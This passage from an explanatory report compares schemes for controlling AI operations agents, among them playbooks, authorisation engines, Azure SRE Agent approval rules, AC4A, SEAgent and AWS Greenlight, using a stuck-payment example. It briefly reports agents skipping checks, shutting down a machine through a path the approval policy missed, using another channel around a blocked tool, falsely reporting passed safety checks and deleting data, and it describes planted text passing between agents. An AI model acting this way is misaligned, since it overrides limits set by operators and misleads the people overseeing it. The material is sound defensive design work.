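For the payment queue, a playbook called "set a stuck payment aside" might run these steps:

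1. Confirm that the order has been processing for at least ten minutes.
2. Ask the payment provider whether it charged the card, and stop if it did.
3. Move the payment to a holding queue.
4. Restart the worker.
5. Wait two minutes, then alert an engineer if the queue is not shrinking.

The agent supplies only the order number. Ordinary code runs the checks, so the agent can't use a similar case in its memory as a reason to skip one, as Microsoft's agent did before the shutdown.

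An agent without write permission can still cause a change if it can start a playbook. If the shop also had a "purge the queue" playbook, denying the agent direct writes would do little to protect the payments. Malik and colleagues therefore limit which changes agents can trigger. Configuration changes need a temporary permission that lasts up to eight hours, and an agent can make them only through a playbook. For the riskiest production writes, several people must approve each operation, and an agent can't submit the request.

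Playbooks also cover only the faults their authors expected. Setting a payment aside can help with many faults, but nobody would have written a playbook for a checkout page that leaves the currency blank until that had happened. An agent can still run a good playbook on the wrong order.

### Testing Microsoft's figures

Malik and colleagues report that the system ran for eight months without an unauthorised write. It carried out 1,474 playbook runs, blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so they hardly slowed the agents.

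The engine refuses writes that the policy doesn't permit, so the absence of unauthorised writes mainly shows that the engine worked and wasn't bypassed. A playbook that restarted the wrong device would still count as authorised. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,474 runs were mistakes, which would be more useful for judging the agents' decisions.

Blocking all 47 attempts is a good result, but the sample is small. If the attempts are independent and the system misses a share *m* of attempts, the chance of blocking all 47 is (1 − *m*)^47. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 6.2%, so the upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is about 6.2%. The attempts may not be independent, because an agent may repeat the same invalid call many times. If the 47 attempts were ten different attempts with repeats, the upper bound would be about 26%.

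The calculation also leaves out attempts that nobody detected. If the authorisation engine both detects and blocks attempts, a call that goes around the engine appears in neither count. Elsewhere at Microsoft, the Azure SRE Agent could get around a block on an action in one tool by using another channel. A better test would have people try to get past the engine by every route they could think of, and count how often they succeed.

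The paper is also inconsistent about how many operations the system handled. Its abstract mentions thousands a day, while a table gives 450 a day for all the agents together. The larger figure might include the steps inside playbooks, but each run would then need roughly 250 steps to raise the daily total from 450 to 2,000, assuming the 1,474 runs were spread over eight months, or about six a day.

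At the 0.3% false-denial rate, the system would wrongly refuse one or two out of 450 legitimate operations a day, or nine out of 3,000. Either number is probably tolerable for routine work, though a wrong refusal could come in the middle of an outage.

Two limitations matter more for operations teams. The person an agent works for must have an active session, so the agent can't easily respond to an alarm at night. The rules also apply to each agent separately, and Malik and colleagues say they have not fully dealt with one agent's output feeding another. For example, an agent allowed to write to a monitoring service could pass planted text to the next agent that reads from that service.

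### Reads run, writes wait

The Azure SRE Agent has a much simpler rule. Reads run without approval, writes need a person's approval, and deletions are blocked. An agent could investigate the payment queue on its own, but it would need an engineer's approval to restart the worker or add more workers, and it could not purge the queue.

The rule is easy to understand and works even for faults nobody expected. But it treats every write alike, so restarting a test worker takes as much of an engineer's time as restarting the live one. Frequent requests also make reviewers less attentive. The rule only covers actions that are sent for approval, and Microsoft explains that the agent shut down the virtual machine "through a path the approval policy never intercepted".

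Microsoft is building a risk score to replace the blanket rule. Before an action runs, a guard outside the agent's reasoning checks the operation, the target and whether the evidence is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions with good evidence go ahead, while actions on critical targets, or with too little evidence, wait for a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. Microsoft says that scheduled tasks and incidents can already start an investigation in which the agent takes low-risk actions alone, but it has published no error rates for the guard.

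The payment example shows how hard the evidence is to score. When the model proposed a restart, the log was only minutes old, and the database also showed that order 48213 was stuck. But the evidence was incomplete, because the log began six minutes after the fault. A guard that checked only whether the evidence was recent and corroborated might have approved the restart. To catch the mistake, it would have had to compare the log's start time with the time the order last changed.

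The guard also needs to get its evidence from the tools' own records. If it accepts the agent's summary, it could approve a shutdown because the agent wrongly reported passing all five safety checks.

### Permission for one payment, and rules users cannot waive

Researchers have developed more precise permissions than most products offer. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that grants an agent access to particular resources, such as one month of a calendar instead of all of it. Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy and reports which permissions a call needs. The framework allows the call only if the agent's permissions cover all of them.

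Suppose the shop grants its agent permission to delete order 48213 from the payment queue. A call to delete that order needs exactly this permission, so subtracting the granted permission from the required one leaves nothing, and the call goes ahead. A purge needs permission to delete all 310 orders in the queue. Subtracting the one granted leaves 309, so the framework refuses. Permission to read the whole queue doesn't help, because the framework checks each kind of action separately.

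AC4A depends on the application to report accurately what an action would do. If the queue's developers mistakenly described a purge as deleting a single payment, AC4A would allow the purge. Sharma and Grossman say their framework can ensure only that an action is permitted, not that it is correct. An agent asked to find room in a calendar might delete existing meetings, and the framework would prevent this only if the agent lacked permission to delete them.

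Who decides also depends on what happens after a refusal. AC4A can tell the agent to ask the user for permission, look for another way, or propose a new permission for the user to approve. In its most permissive mode, called YOLO, a language model grants any missing permission and the agent tries again. However precise the permissions are, no person decides whether to grant them in this mode, and Sharma and Grossman warn that it provides no security apart from a log.

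Users can also grant agents too many permissions. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that neither users nor their programs can override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a framework called SEAgent, which labels every agent, tool and database and records how information flows between them. A rule can depend on where information came from as well as on the action the agent is attempting. In a smart home, for instance, the system could stop an agent from opening the front door in response to a message left by a guest.

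SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks it was tested on, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. An earlier design, IsolateGPT, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly blocked up to 20% of actions in tasks that needed several tools.

These results apply only to attacks. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent never exceeds its task unless somebody leads it to, but the deletions at Replit and PocketOS and the shutdown at Microsoft involved no attacker. A rule based on the source of information could also trigger too often in operations work. If the shop required approval for any change made after an agent had read text that outsiders can write, nearly every repair would need approval, because the agent starts by reading the logs, which can contain such text.

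### What AWS Greenlight proves

AWS Greenlight, the service previewed in December 2026, examines a set of rules before any agent works under them. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, and CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A language model drafts rules from the customer's procedures, security standards and records of what its agents did before.
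2. Greenlight translates the rules into mathematical logic.
3. A solver, a program that searches for logical counterexamples, looks for any order of tool calls that would break a rule. It also looks for rules that conflict, and for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.
4. The customer approves the rules.
5. Software outside the agent checks each tool call and blocks any that would violate them.

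AWS already had a product for step 5, Policy in AgentCore, which it described as applying outside the agent's reasoning loop. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026) reported the product's full release in March. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, sees the advance search for violations and rules that depend on what has already happened in a task as new.

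Such a rule could have helped in the payment example. The shop could allow an agent to restart the worker only after reading the worker's log from the minute the oldest unfinished order last changed. The solver could then prove that no sequence of tool calls leads to a restart unless the agent has read that part of the log. Under this rule, the agent would have seen the 14:02 warning before a restart, though it might still have ignored it. Somebody would also have had to think of the rule before the incident.

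A proof of this kind establishes that no permitted sequence of calls breaks the stated rule, provided that the description of the tools is accurate and every call passes through the checkpoint. That is a stronger result than testing can give, because tests cover only the cases somebody tried. But each of those conditions can fail:

- Greenlight assumes that tools report truthfully. If a faulty identity check returns "verified" for everyone, the proof still holds and strangers get in.
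- A rule written for one spelling of a name doesn't cover another, the same weakness as in Microsoft's `prod-.*` pattern.
- The check of an agent's permissions covers the route the customer specifies. It doesn't confirm that the agent has no other route.
- The solver can't reach an answer to some questions.
- A consistent set of rules can still be the wrong set.

AWS documents many of these limits, according to Dickson, but its chief executive, Matt Garman, made a broader claim at the launch. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes him as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That can be true only after the customer's instruction has been translated into logic. A customer who writes "never restart payment workers at busy times" might mean Friday evenings, while the drafted rule covers office hours. The solver would prove that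 the agent obeys the office-hours rule, and the agent could still restart the workers on a Friday evening.

Garman also argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. That is roughly right (0.999^1,000 is 36.8%) if errors are independent and any single error ruins the task. But most of an operations agent's steps are reads, and it can often correct a bad query with another. If nine of an incident's 300 calls can change anything, as the Kiro team's proportion of reads would suggest, the chance of no error among those nine is 99.1%.

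Much depends on how a rule is worded, as AWS's own example shows. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) describes an airline that rebooks passengers 100,000 times a day. If one rebooking in a hundred went wrong, 1,000 people could be left without a flight. Greenlight suggested a rule against stranding any passenger and proved that it holds. A rule about tool calls can stop an agent from cancelling a seat before it has confirmed another, but passengers can still be stranded if a storm grounds every aircraft. The proof must therefore cover only the agent's actions.

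### Three repairs under six schemes

The next table shows how each scheme would probably treat the three actions on the live payment system. Only the Azure SRE Agent's rule gives a definite answer for all three. The other answers depend on what the shop wrote into its policies.

| Scheme | Restart the worker | Add two workers | Purge the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's network rules | Through a playbook, if one exists | Through a playbook, with a limit on the number | Several people must approve; the agent can't ask them to |
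| Azure SRE Agent's current rule | Waits for a person | Waits for a person | Blocked |
| Azure SRE Agent's planned risk score | Might run, because the evidence is recent and agrees | Should wait, because nothing shows a shortage of workers | Should wait, because the damage would be severe |
| AC4A | Runs if somebody granted "restart" for this worker | Runs if somebody granted "scale" for this service | Refused unless a grant covers every payment |
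| SEAgent | May need approval, because the agent has read outsiders' text | The same | A rule can block it |
| AWS Greenlight | Runs only if the approved rules are satisfied | The same; a rule can limit the number | Blocked unless a rule allows it |

All six can stop the purge, the only one of the three actions that would lose real payments. None of the six reliably stops the restart, although it was the wrong repair, because a sensible policy permits restarts. The person who had to approve the restart in the original example didn't stop it either, but it wasted only four minutes.

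### Making mistakes reversible

An organisation can accept more wrong decisions if it can undo them. The PocketOS deletion caused days of disruption partly because the only recent backups the company could see were in the same volume as the database. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, so it should be in a separate account with its own login. It also has to be recent, because if the shop backs up its orders every hour, it can lose up to an hour of them.

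Delayed deletion is quicker to recover from. A purge could move the 310 payments to a holding area for 48 hours before erasing them, as Railway now does with deleted volumes. An engineer who noticed within an hour could put them all back. But the shop would first need to check each payment with the provider, in case the worker had charged the card just before the purge.

A dry run can catch a mistake in advance when the danger lies in the action's size or target. For a purge, it might report "310 payments in the live queue", which would alert anyone who expected a test queue. For a restart, it would report that one worker would be replaced, but it could not predict that the new worker would hang on the same order.

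Staged rollout is better at catching faults that appear only in use. The shop could send its repaired checkout page to 5% of customers first, and continue only if their orders arrive with a currency. The stage has to last long enough for a rare fault to appear. If one order in 2,000 has the fault and the first stage covers 200 orders, the chance that any of them has it is about 10%.

A rate limit reduces the damage from repeated actions, but it doesn't help when a single call does all the damage. If an agent wrongly deletes one file a second and people take 11 minutes to notice and stop it, it deletes 660 files. With a limit of one a minute, it deletes 11. Malik and colleagues set limits for each agent and tool, and their rules can also restrict an agent to ten devices in an incident.

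Every agent also needs a stop control that works from outside its environment. The control should withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel whatever is waiting to run, because ending the chat isn't enough if the agent has already started a playbook or a helper. Stopping a repair halfway can also do harm. If someone stopped the payment playbook after step 3, order 48213 would be in the holding queue and the worker would still be hung. Whoever writes the playbook should therefore mark the points where stopping is safe.

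A stop control is too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, and data that an agent has sent to a stranger can't be retrieved. Actions like these have to be approved or refused before the agent carries them out.

### What auditors require

Many organisations must follow outside rules on who approves a change. The online shop accepts card payments, so it must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1 (2024) requires a procedure for changes to live systems. Each change needs a description and a reason, an assessment of its effect on security, documented approval by authorised people, testing, and a way to return to a secure state if it fails. The standard also requires organisations to separate roles between live and test environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

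A person doesn't have to approve every restart. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lets an organisation determine which types of change need formal review. The shop could treat its playbook as the controlled change. Its engineers would review and approve the playbook once, along with the conditions for using it, and an agent could then run it without further approval. A command the agent composed during the incident would not have had that review.

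Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. The European Union's 2024 technical standards for financial firms (Delegated Regulation 2024/1774) apply it to changes by requiring the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and carry it out.

Agents make this rule easy to break by accident. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix the checkout page, the agent submits the change under its own identity, and the engineer approves it. The repository shows an author and a different reviewer, but only one person was involved. The shop should require approval from someone who didn't give the agent its task. Approval by a second agent wouldn't clearly satisfy the rule either, particularly if the same team runs both agents or they use the same model, which might make the same mistake twice.

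Outages often don't leave time for this. The EU standards allow emergency changes, but firms must have safeguards for them and document, reassess and approve them afterwards. An agent could therefore make an urgent repair at night under a procedure the firm had already set up, with an independent review the next morning.

Auditors also need records. PCI DSS requires each log entry to record the user, the type of event, the time, whether the event succeeded, where it came from and what it affected. A business must keep these logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. It may use shared accounts only as an exception, and must still be able to trace every action to one person. A team that directs an agent through a shared account can't trace actions this way unless separate records show who made each request.

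A log could meet these requirements without showing why the engineer restarted the payment worker. Microsoft asks its own teams whether the platform can also identify the evidence behind each consequential action and the authority it ran under. For the restart, that record would include the log the model had read, so a reviewer could see that this log began six minutes too late.
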